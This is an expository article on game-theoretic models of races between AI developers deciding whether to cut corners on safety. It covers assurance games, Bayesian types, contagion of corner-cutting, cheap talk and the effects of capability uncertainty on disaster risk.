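# Uncertainty about rivals' commitment to AI safety: what the game-theoretic models show

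## Complete and incomplete information in a contest over safety

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Over the past decade, economists, political scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have applied it to the competition to build advanced AI, in which the players are companies or, in some models, states. They start from the premise that safety slows a developer down. A developer that tests its systems thoroughly, or holds one back until it works as intended, gives rivals time to pull ahead. *Cutting corners* means devoting less to safety than one could in order to advance faster, and *playing safe* means the opposite.

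How much a developer spends on safety may depend on what it expects from its rivals, but it often cannot tell what they will do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins from this exchange. In September Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI firms soon backed him. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

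### Two games that look alike

In the simplest model of this problem, two firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to play safe or cut corners, so there are four possible outcomes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses this setup and defines a firm as "cooperating" if it maintains some acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Two firms that cooperate in this sense can still compete as hard as they like over research and products.

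The firms' choices then depend on how each ranks the four outcomes. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a firm most prefers to cut corners while its rival plays safe, followed by both playing safe, both cutting corners, and playing safe alone. Cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms cut corners and end up worse off than if both had played safe. Learning more about the rival would not help, because a firm would cut corners even if it knew its rival would play safe.

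The *assurance game*, also known as the stag hunt, differs only in that the top two outcomes change places, so a firm likes it best when both play safe. Each firm now does best by matching its rival's choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both firms play safe and one in which both cut corners. In either, neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Which equilibrium a firm should aim for depends on what it expects its rival to do, so this is the game in which doubt about a rival does damage.

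Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Cobben, Huang and colleagues, who built it, also had a language model match 604 AI risks that involve several actors to six standard games, and the average risk fitted about three. They told the model to list every plausible match, which raises the average, but the result still suggests that the choice of game depends partly on how one describes the risk.

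Whether the unsafe choice earns more can also depend on whether one looks at a single round or the whole race. In the simulated race of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5, and within a round the unsafe choice earns more whatever the rival does. But at the end of the race, a company that has often chosen the unsafe option may lose everything it earned.

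Which game the developers are in depends most of all on how dangerous the technology is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. In a short race where unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the developers do better when all of them are unsafe if the probability of disaster is below 0.33. Above 0.33, they would do better if all played safe, but a population of developers that copy whoever is doing well still drifts towards unsafe play until the probability reaches 0.78. If we ignore the small rewards for intermediate steps, cutting corners is the better response to a safe rival up to a probability of about 0.67. The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma between 0.33 and 0.67 and in an assurance game above that, though between 0.67 and 0.78 they still end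 up in the worse equilibrium, where all of them are unsafe.

*Racing to Ruin* finds a similar dividing line in a race that unfolds over time. A firm keeps developing regardless of its rival when the risk is low relative to the profits from going further. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call a problem of "coordination, not competition". Two firms that disagree about the danger of the same technology could therefore be playing different games without knowing it.

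### How sure a careful firm has to be

The table gives example payoffs for two kinds of firm, which differ only in the reward for cutting corners while the rival plays safe.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm plays safe | 4 | 0 |
| Careful firm cuts corners | 3 | 1 |
| Opportunist plays safe | 4 | 0 |
| Opportunist cuts corners | 5 | 1 |

The opportunist has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners earns it 5 rather than 4 against a safe rival and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that cuts corners, so it always cuts corners. The careful firm has the preferences of the assurance game, so its best choice depends on what its rival does. If it believes its rival will play safe with probability *p*, playing safe earns it 4*p* on average and cutting corners earns it 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Playing safe is at least as good when 4*p* ≥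 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is at least 1/2.

Askell and colleagues state the condition for any payoffs. Write *a* for the payoff when both play safe, *b* for playing safe alone, *c* for cutting corners alone and *d* for both cutting corners. A firm should play safe if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. For a firm in an assurance game, the probability at which the two sides are equal is

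*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

Here *d* − *b* is what a firm loses by playing safe against a rival that cuts corners, and *a* − *c* is what it gains by matching a safe rival. If the payoff from playing safe alone were −2 rather than 0, perhaps because a firm that falls behind never catches up, a firm would need to be 3/4 sure that its rival will play safe before doing so itself. If the payoff from cutting corners alone were 3.5 rather than 3, it would need to be 2/3 sure. Once *c* is larger than *a*, the firm is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by cutting corners, however sure it is that its rival will play safe.

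Askell and colleagues regard the assurance game as easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because any change to payoffs or probabilities that would fix the prisoner's dilemma would also fix the assurance game, but not the reverse. They add that repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make it resemble an assurance game, since a firm that expects later retaliation gains less from betraying its rival. They also admit that their model is crude. Real firms can invest in safety to any degree, and a firm may cut corners unintentionally because it didn't foresee the effects of a small safety budget.

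### Types and beliefs

The source of *p* is still unexplained. Under *complete information*, every player knows every player's payoffs and options, and knows that the others know them. A careful firm could then work out from its rival's payoffs what the rival will do. Under *incomplete information*, at least one player lacks some of this knowledge and has to act on a probability instead.

For a long time game theorists had no good way to handle incomplete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained the difficulty using the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. What the first firm should do depends on what it believes about the second firm's payoffs. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's payoffs, what it thinks the second firm believes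 about the first firm's beliefs, and so on without end.

Harsanyi's solution was to add a move at the start of the game, in which a lottery assigns each player a *type*. A type is a player's private characteristics, such as its costs or how much it values safety. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. One can also picture the players as people picked at random from a population with known proportions of each type. The endless chain of beliefs about beliefs disappears because every player reasons from the same odds. A player's strategy is now a rule for what it would do as each type it might have been.

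In Part II of the same work, Harsanyi (1968) showed that the ordinary equilibria of this enlarged game give equilibria of the original one. Economists now call such a solution a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each type, in which every type does the best it can given its beliefs about the others. Here, the equilibrium must specify what the careful firm and the opportunist each do, and neither may gain by doing something else.

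The device requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, meaning that all of them could have come from one shared set of odds. Part III (1968) distinguishes games that meet this condition from games that do not. The condition is a strong one for AI developers, because only a few companies are at the frontier and there is no long record from which they could all estimate how many developers are careful. Two of them might hold quite different views of the odds.

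### The same doubt can push either way

Suppose firms meet in random pairs, and each is careful with a fixed, known probability and an opportunist otherwise. Two careful firms that recognise each other could both play safe or both cut corners, so assume that careful firms reach the safe equilibrium wherever one exists.

In the first case, 40% of firms are careful. If types are visible, a careful firm plays safe against another careful firm but cuts corners against an opportunist, because it knows the opportunist will do the same. Both firms are careful in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of pairs, so 16% of firms play safe. If types are hidden, a careful firm expects its rival to play safe with probability 0.4 at most, because opportunists never do. That is below the 1/2 required for a careful firm to play safe, so every firm cuts corners.

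When 60% of firms are careful, the comparison reverses, and more firms play safe if types are hidden. Only 36% of firms play safe when types are visible. When types are hidden, a careful firm expects a safe rival with probability 0.6, which is high enough for it to play safe too, so all the careful firms do and the share is 60%.

| Careful firms | Firms playing safe, types visible | Firms playing safe, types hidden | Pairs in which both play safe, types visible | Pairs in which both play safe, types hidden |
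|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 36% | 60% | 36% | 36% |

In this example, uncertainty about rivals reduces safety only when fewer than half of firms are careful. Otherwise, it leads careful firms to play safe in cases where they would have cut corners if they had known whom they faced.

The last two columns make the extra safety in the 60% case look less valuable. All of it comes from careful firms that have unknowingly met an opportunist, and each of those firms gets 0. Hiding types lowers a careful firm's average payoff from 2.8 to 2.4 and raises an opportunist's from 1 to 3.4. The share of pairs in which both firms play safe stays the same. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, hiding types does not reduce the risk at 60% and increases it at 40%.

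When types are hidden, all firms cutting corners is also an equilibrium, no matter how many of them are careful. If a careful firm expects the other careful firms to cut corners, it puts the probability *p* that a rival will play safe at zero and should cut corners too. A firm can therefore believe there is a 60% chance that its rival is careful, meaning that the rival would stop or slow when the danger warrants it, and still see no chance that the rival will play safe. *Trust* can mean the first probability, but Askell and colleagues use the word for the second. To play safe, a careful firm has to believe both that its rival is careful and that the rival expects safe play in return.

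With only two types, the example leaves out two complications. When firms' commitment to safety varies by degree, fear of the least committed can spread to the rest. A rival may also learn about a firm's type from its conduct in the safe equilibrium at 60%, where the types act differently (a *separating* equilibrium), but not at 40%, where they act alike (a *pooling* equilibrium).

### Motives, actions and capability

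The firms in this example could not see each other's motives. A developer may also be unable to see what its rival is currently doing, for instance whether a company that promised to slow down is secretly speeding up. It may also not know how capable the rival's systems are.

Formally, unknown motives and unknown capability can both be treated as part of a player's type. Harsanyi gives the example of an army that does not know how many firearms the enemy has, and shows that one can always rewrite such ignorance as ignorance of payoffs. A *hidden action* is different because it is a move in the game, not part of the game's rules. Game theorists call uncertainty about moves *imperfect* information, and Harsanyi warned in a footnote against confusing it with incomplete information.

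The practical remedies differ too. An inspector might catch a secret training run, and a test might measure what a system can do, but nobody can inspect a motive, so rivals have to infer it from conduct.

Recent models of AI races differ in what they leave uncertain. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh separate how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped from how likely it thinks the rival is to be a type that never stops. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* varies what states know about capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal progress is hidden until deployment, so until then its rival is uncertain about both how fast the firm is moving and how far it has got.

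It is easy to cite a result about one kind of uncertainty in support of a claim about another. Askell and colleagues do this mildly in a footnote. They argue that firms need not know how much their rivals invest in safety, since they can act on what they expect, and then refer the reader to a race model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. That model varies what developers know about capability. The developers in the model also make their choices once and for all, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin*, the question of whether they can observe one another does not arise. The model therefore cannot show whether monitoring a rival's conduct makes a race safer or more dangerous.

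## How a small share of reckless rivals can make everyone cut corners

In the example with careful firms and opportunists, every careful firm needed the same confidence in its rival before playing safe. If the confidence needed instead varies from firm to firm, fear of the firms most inclined to cut corners can lead the next most inclined to cut corners too, and so on until every firm does, even though most pairs would have preferred to play safe together.

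In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) worked out when a small share of reckless rivals can make everyone else behave as they do. Their paper is about two governments deciding whether to acquire new weapons, and it does not discuss AI. They say their arguments apply to any game of this kind in which the players' types are private and independent of one another, and they give bank runs as another example. Applying their result to AI means reading "acquire weapons" as "cut corners on safety", which is valid only as far as AI developers resemble the governments in the model.

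### How the fear spreads

Two firms choose once, at the same time, between playing safe and cutting corners. A firm that cuts corners suffers a private loss *c*, which could include the accident risk it brings on itself, damage to its reputation or the objections of its staff. If only one firm cuts corners, it also gains *µ* from getting ahead, and the other loses *d* from falling behind.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival cuts corners |
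|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | 0 | −*d* |
| Firm cuts corners | *µ* − *c* | −*c* |

A firm's type is its cost *c*, and nothing else is hidden.

Suppose a firm thinks its rival will cut corners with probability *q*. Playing safe earns it −*qd* on average, and cutting corners earns it (1 − *q*)*µ* − *c*. It therefore cuts corners if *c* is at most *µ* + *q*(*d* − *µ*). Because *d* is larger than *µ*, this threshold rises with *q*, so a firm that thinks its rival is more likely to cut corners will accept a higher cost to do so itself.

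Now suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with *µ* = 0.1 and *d* = 1.1. The 10% of firms with costs below 0.1 are reckless, meaning they cut corners whatever their rival does. A firm with a cost of 0.15 would play safe if it were sure its rival would too, but there is at least a 10% chance that its rival is reckless. At 10%, playing safe loses it 0.11 on average (a tenth of 1.1), while cutting corners loses it only 0.06, because a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 offsets part of its 0.15 cost. It therefore cuts corners, as does every other firm with a cost up to 0.2.

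All firms can follow this reasoning, so they now expect at least 20% of rivals to cut corners, which raises the threshold to 0.3. The threshold rises by 0.1 with each step of reasoning and reaches 1 at the tenth. At that point even the firm that most dislikes cutting corners does so, because it would lose 1 by cutting corners and 1.1 by staying safe. Everyone cutting corners is the only equilibrium, and firms lose 0.5 on average, whereas they would have lost nothing if all had stayed safe. If the firms had known each other's types, any two with costs above 0.1 could have settled on safety, and 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) are of this kind.

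Making reckless firms rarer does not help here. If *µ* falls to 0.01, so that only 1% of firms are reckless, the threshold still reaches 1, but it takes 27 rounds instead of ten. An equilibrium in which everyone plays safe appears only when there are no reckless firms.

### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same worry in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each might because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether two rational players could be caught in such a "multiplier" effect, in which small initial probabilities of attack grow as each side's fear feeds the other's.

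In the simplest case, a small share of reckless rivals cannot make everyone cut corners, according to Schelling (1980), a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He gave each side a probability of attacking irrationally and let both sides know both probabilities. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking alone 0.5, being attacked −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Neither side attacks on purpose if both probabilities are below one half, but both do if either is above it. Each side's fear of the other's fear does not gradually raise the chance of an attack. To get a gradual escalation, Schelling had to assume either that people shoot out of nervousness or that each side relies on a warning system and makes it more sensitive, and so more prone to false alarms, as the danger grows.

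In Schelling's simple case each side has a single, known tipping point, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model each type has its own, and neither side knows the rival's type. When one type stops playing safe, the next has more to fear from its rival. This contagion also depends on mutual doubt and, as Baliga and Sjöström note, cannot occur if both sides know one player's type. In the running example, if everyone knew the second firm's cost, that firm could play safe whenever its cost was at least 0.2, because it would have only the 10% of firms that are reckless to fear. Both firms would then play safe in 72% of pairs, so revealing one firm's cost would achieve most of the gain from revealing both.

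### What the collapse depends on

The result depends on how much a firm loses by playing safe against a rival that cuts corners. The 2004 paper assumes that this loss exceeds even the highest cost of cutting corners, so no firm would play safe against a rival it knew to be cutting them. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) drops that assumption for costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and derives the threshold at which corner-cutting stops spreading, *µ*/(1 − *d* + *µ*). The table applies the formula with *µ* = 0.1.

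| Loss *d* from playing safe against a cutter | Firms that cut corners | Pairs in which both play safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.0 or more | 100% | 0% |

In every row 10% of firms are reckless, and 81% of pairs could have settled on safety if each firm had known the other's type. At *d* = 0.6 the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, approaching 0.2. The same reasoning works starting from the most careful firms. Those with costs above 0.6 play safe whatever happens, so at most 60% of firms cut corners. That makes it worthwhile for every firm with a cost above 0.4 to play safe, then every firm above 0.3, then 0.25, and this sequence also approaches 0.2.

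For AI developers, the size of *d* depends largely on whether a firm that falls behind can catch up. If a lead of a few months fades, *d* is modest and a few reckless firms do limited damage. If the first firm to build some system keeps its advantage permanently, *d* may be large enough that every firm cuts corners. A firm's belief about whether it could catch up matters as much as the truth, and raising *d* from 0.9 to 1 increases the share of firms cutting corners from half to all.

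The distribution of costs matters too. Suppose that 10% of firms are still reckless and *d* is still 1.1, but that no firm has a cost between 0.1 and 0.25. Fear of the reckless firms raises the threshold to 0.2, but no other firm has a cost that low, so the contagion can stop at 10%. Everyone cutting corners remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. Baliga and Sjöström's general requirement, the *multiplier condition*, is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of firms with costs no higher than *c*. That is, if a firm expects all firms with lower costs than its own to cut corners, its expected loss from playing safe must be at least as large as its cost of cutting them. Evenly spread costs meet the condition whenever *d* is at least as large as the highest cost, but a distribution in which low costs are rare enough does not.

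Collapse is therefore unavoidable only if firms are quite unsure how much their rivals mind cutting corners. If they knew that nearly all rivals had costs close to 0.5, most steps in the chain would be missing. AI developers may well be that unsure, but nobody has measured these costs, and the model assumes they are evenly spread for mathematical convenience.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) arrives at a single equilibrium by a different route. In a *global game*, each player sees the true payoffs with a little noise, so neither is quite sure what the other has seen. As the noise shrinks, the players settle on the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. When both players have the same payoffs, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a rival equally likely to choose either action. The careful firm in the earlier table is on the borderline because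 it had to be exactly 1/2 sure of its rival.

In this example, playing safe is risk-dominant only if the two firms' costs add up to more than *d* + *µ*, or 1.2, which is true of 32% of pairs. By this criterion, most of the pairs that could play safe under exact knowledge would cut corners under nearly exact knowledge. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) doubt that the criterion suits most real conflicts, since vanishing noise means each side is almost certain of the other's payoffs.

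That later paper also allows types to be related. Two AI firms' costs probably are related, because both depend on how dangerous the same technology is. A firm that is nearly reckless then has reason to think its rival is reckless too, which intensifies the fear. But when types are very closely related, each firm is also less uncertain about its rival, so the overall effect can go either way.

### Why costless messages can work

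Suppose the firms can talk before they choose. Their statements are *cheap talk*, meaning that they are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Talking seems unlikely to help, because every firm wants its rival to play safe whatever it plans to do itself. All of them should therefore send whichever message sounds most reassuring, so their rivals learn nothing from it.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under the multiplier condition, firms cannot solve this problem by having those with low costs admit that they are inclined to cut corners while the others promise safety. An admission would put the rival on guard, so firms with low costs would rather promise safety too. They would be honest only if the promise gained them nothing, and in that case everyone cuts corners regardless of what anyone said.

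A more complicated arrangement does work, provided reckless firms are rare. It divides firms into three groups, labelled here by their attitude to cutting corners. The paper calls them very tough, fairly tough and normal. There are two messages, "Dove" (conciliatory) and "Hawk" (aggressive).

| Type of firm | Message | If both say Dove | If both say Hawk | If the messages differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
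| Eager (lowest costs) | Dove | Cuts corners | – | Cuts corners |
| Wavering | Hawk | – | Plays safe | Cuts corners |
| Reluctant (highest costs) | Dove | Plays safe | – | Cuts corners |

A reluctant firm says Dove because most other firms are reluctant too, and saying Hawk would lead it into a race with them. An eager firm says Dove so that reluctant rivals keep playing safe while it cuts corners. Wavering firms want to match their rival, so they gain the most from knowing what it will do. They say Hawk, which makes more rivals cut corners but removes the doubt, because a wavering firm then plays safe with rivals that also said Hawk and cuts corners against everyone else.

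Two firms on the borders between the groups must be indifferent between the messages. Write *L* for the cost at which eager firms give way to wavering ones and *H* for the cost at which wavering firms give way to reluctant ones. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the conditions are

(*H* − *L*)*L* = (1 − *H*)*µ* and [1 − 2(*H* − *L*)]*H* = *Ld*.

In the first, a firm at *L* compares saying Hawk with saying Dove and then cutting corners. Saying Hawk saves it the cost of cutting corners whenever it meets another wavering firm, while saying Dove earns it *µ* whenever it meets a reluctant one. In the second, a firm at *H* compares saying Hawk with saying Dove and trusting other Doves. If it trusts them, it bears the cost of cutting corners less often but loses *d* whenever it meets an eager firm.

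With *d* = 1.1 and *µ* = 0.01, *L* is about 0.20 and *H* about 0.24 in the better of the two solutions. Only 4% of firms say Hawk, but that is enough to stop the contagion. Once both firms have said Dove, each knows that the other's cost is not between 0.20 and 0.24, which is the same kind of gap that stopped the contagion before. Both firms play safe in 58% of pairs, only one cuts corners in 31%, and both cut corners in 11%. Without messages, both firms would cut corners in every pair.

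Hearing "Dove" slightly raises a firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is eager, from 20% to 21%. The message still helps because it rules out the wavering firms, whose likely reaction would have continued the chain reaction. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the two kinds of Dove with British naval diplomacy. Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany before the First World War, while Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

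### When messages fail

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race approaches zero as reckless types become rarer. In the running example, it falls slowly. Both firms play safe in 82% of pairs if 0.1% of firms are reckless, 58% if 1% are, and 39% if 5% are. At 10%, the share in the original example, the two conditions have no solution and this arrangement breaks down. Baliga and Sjöström leave open whether a mediator could still help at that point.

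In any equilibrium where talk averts some races, reckless types sometimes cut corners against a rival that plays safe, because they would never reveal themselves in advance. Every type is still better off than it would be without talk. But the public may not be better off if one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, because at least one firm cuts corners in 42% of pairs even when only 1% of firms are reckless.

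The arrangement also depends on the firms agreeing about what the messages mean. If each firm expects the other to ignore them, ignoring them is also an equilibrium. Talk helps only when the problem is doubt about motives, so it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma or against the false alarms in Schelling's warning systems.

Messages from a third party can make matters worse. *The Hobbesian Trap* adds a provocateur who knows firm A's type, wants A to cut corners and can make one public statement. In AI, this might be an investor who wants A to race. In the milder case, *d* = 0.6, both firms' thresholds were 0.2. A hawkish statement from the provocateur raises A's threshold to 0.4 and B's to 0.6, because each firm expects the other to react. This happens even though both firms know what the provocateur wants.

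The provocateur's silence also does some harm. The provocateur speaks only when doing so would change A's mind, so B takes silence as a sign that A may already intend to cut corners, and the thresholds rise to about 0.22 for A and 0.23 for B. The firms cannot escape by resolving to ignore the provocateur, because neither gains from ignoring a statement if it expects the other to respond.

### Choosing in turn

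The contagion also depends on the firms choosing without seeing each other's choice. Suppose that in the original example, with *d* = 1.1 and 10% of firms reckless, one firm makes an irreversible choice and the other sees it before choosing. The second firm will then copy the first, unless it is reckless, in which case it will cut corners regardless. The first firm therefore loses 0.11 on average by playing safe and *c* by cutting corners, so it plays safe whenever *c* is at least 0.11. Both firms play safe in 80% of pairs, almost as many as if they had known each other's types. A visible first move helps more here than messages can, because the three-group arrangement has already broken down at this share of reckless firms.

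Schelling had his two sides take turns, with some chance of an irrational attack at each turn. The outcome was again all or nothing, but the risk of an irrational attack added up over the remaining turns. A risk too small to matter in a single turn could therefore lead whoever moved first in a long game to attack at once.

AI development lies between these cases. Firms choose repeatedly and can see one another's product releases, but much of what they do about safety is hidden from rivals. A firm can also reverse its choice after its rival has followed, which the calculation above rules out.

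### Where weapons and AI safety may differ

The model assumes that the cost of cutting corners is the same whatever the rival does, which Baliga and Sjöström admit is a restriction. This assumption may not suit AI if two careless developers together create a much greater danger than one. A firm might then prefer to play safe when its rival cuts corners, to avoid making a disaster even more likely. Game theorists call this a game of *chicken*, in which each side is more inclined to back down the more aggressive it expects the other to be.

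*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives two cases from a single bargaining game. When conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, aggression by one side provokes aggression by the other. Otherwise, aggression tends to make the other side back down. In this second case, fear of a reckless rival would make a firm more careful, and uncertainty can promote peace, as *The Hobbesian Trap* points out. An AI race could combine a large first-mover advantage with the risk of a very damaging disaster, so this result does not settle which case applies.

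Fear of reckless rivals can push a firm to cut corners or to hold back, depending on whether its restraint alone would make disaster much less likely. If its rival would build the dangerous system anyway, holding back adds little safety and the firm still loses its place in the race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* describes a situation close to this, in which a firm at high risk prefers to stop only if its rival stops, and the fear of reckless rivals can spread as it does in the arms race. But if each additional careless developer adds substantially to the danger, the same fear gives a firm a reason to hold back.

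## Not knowing how capable a rival is

In the arms-race model, a firm cannot tell how much its rival minds cutting corners. A developer may instead have a fair idea of its rival's attitude to safety but not know how good the rival's systems are. The developer then cannot tell whether it is well ahead and free to take its time, or slightly behind and tempted to skip tests.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* that an AI race becomes more dangerous as developers learn more about capabilities. They called this an *information hazard*, meaning that true knowledge does harm. The paper, which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, is the race model that Askell and colleagues cited in their footnote. Its conclusion holds for only part of the range the model covers, and it concerns only capabilities, which are one of the things that rivals hide from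 each other.

### Capability minus safety

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever levels of safety the losing teams chose.

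A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and both are fully safe, so they score 0.5 and 0.2. The weaker team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. Its average payoff would then be almost 0.7, compared with 1 − *e* if it let the stronger team win. It therefore does so if enmity, *e*, is above 0.3.

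The range *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that abandons safety altogether gains one point. That point rarely changes the order of the teams when *µ* is 10, but it is enough to overtake any fully safe rival when *µ* is 0.5.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows every team's capability. A team's type here is its capability. All teams know everything else, including enmity.

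**Nobody knows any team's capability.** All the teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the gain is *esε*/*µ*. But there is a 1/*n* chance that the team would have won anyway, and then the change only makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

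**Each team knows its own capability.** Suppose two teams each devote the same fraction *a* of their capability to safety, so *s* = *ax*. Their scores are then (1 − *a*)*x*, which span a narrower range than their capabilities. The narrower this range, the more potential rivals a team overtakes by making a small cut *ε* in safety. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/[(1 − *a*)*µ*]. A team of capability *x* would already win with probability *x*/*µ*, so its loss from the reduced safety is *εx*/*µ*. Multiplying the extra chance of winning by its value, *eax*, and setting the result equal to this loss gives *a* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *n* teams, the fraction is 1/[1 + *e*(*n* − 1)].

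**Everyone knows everything.** Here only the gap ∆ between the two most capable teams matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − ∆. Winning would then earn it at most *s* − ∆, while losing would earn it (1 − *e*)*s*, so it has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is no higher than ∆/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if ∆ is larger than *e*.

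To get the overall disaster risk, one averages 1 − *s* over all the winners that chance might produce. The table gives the results.

| Who knows capabilities | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, *n* teams, small *µ* | Disaster risk, two teams, larger *µ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 0, once *µ* ≥ 2*e* |
| Each team knows its own | *x*/[1 + *e*(*n* − 1)] | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))] | (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²), once *µ* ≥ 1 + *e* |
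| Everyone | ∆/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²), once *µ* ≥ *e* |

### When knowing more is safer

Three examples with two teams show that the order of the cases can change.

| Enmity and capability range | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

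Shared ignorance is the safest of the three in every row. For any enmity up to 1, a team that knows its own capability never chooses more safety than it would have chosen in ignorance, so strong teams do not offset the weak teams that become less careful. In the last row, every ignorant team chooses a safety of 0.5, while the strongest team possible chooses only 0.33 once teams know their own capabilities. Even a strong team is less careful because the squeezed scores leave weaker rivals close behind it.

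The first two rows fit the claim that more knowledge means more danger. The third does not, because the risk is lower when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues say in their paper, though not in its abstract, that this can happen when enmity and *µ* are low. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) repeat the qualification in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The formulas for two teams show that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge whenever *µ* is no larger than *e* and enmity is below 1.

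When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, which can happen between strong teams as easily as between weak ones. This is why public knowledge is so much worse in the second row. In the third row, almost every team is weak enough to cut corners heavily if it doesn't know its rival's capability, whereas a team that knows it is well behind will often let the leader win.

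In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, on the grounds that research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. This assumption fits less well when a company can test its models against those its rivals have released. If teams can't avoid knowing something about capability, the practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and the model doesn't show that either is better in general. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

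### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues propose lowering it through joint projects, shared technology and agreed aims. Bova and colleagues study another approach, the *windfall clause*, under which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. A firm then loses less if a rival wins, so the clause acts like lower enmity. With two firms, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 2, the risk under public knowledge is 23% without a clause. If both firms pledge all their winnings, the risk falls to zero, and both are better off provided they value a donated prize at least about 60% as much as one they keep.

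Bova and colleagues compare firms that sign an agreement before anyone knows who is ahead with firms that sign after everyone knows. They leave out the case in which each firm knows only its own capability, because a firm's willingness to sign would then tell its rivals something about that capability.

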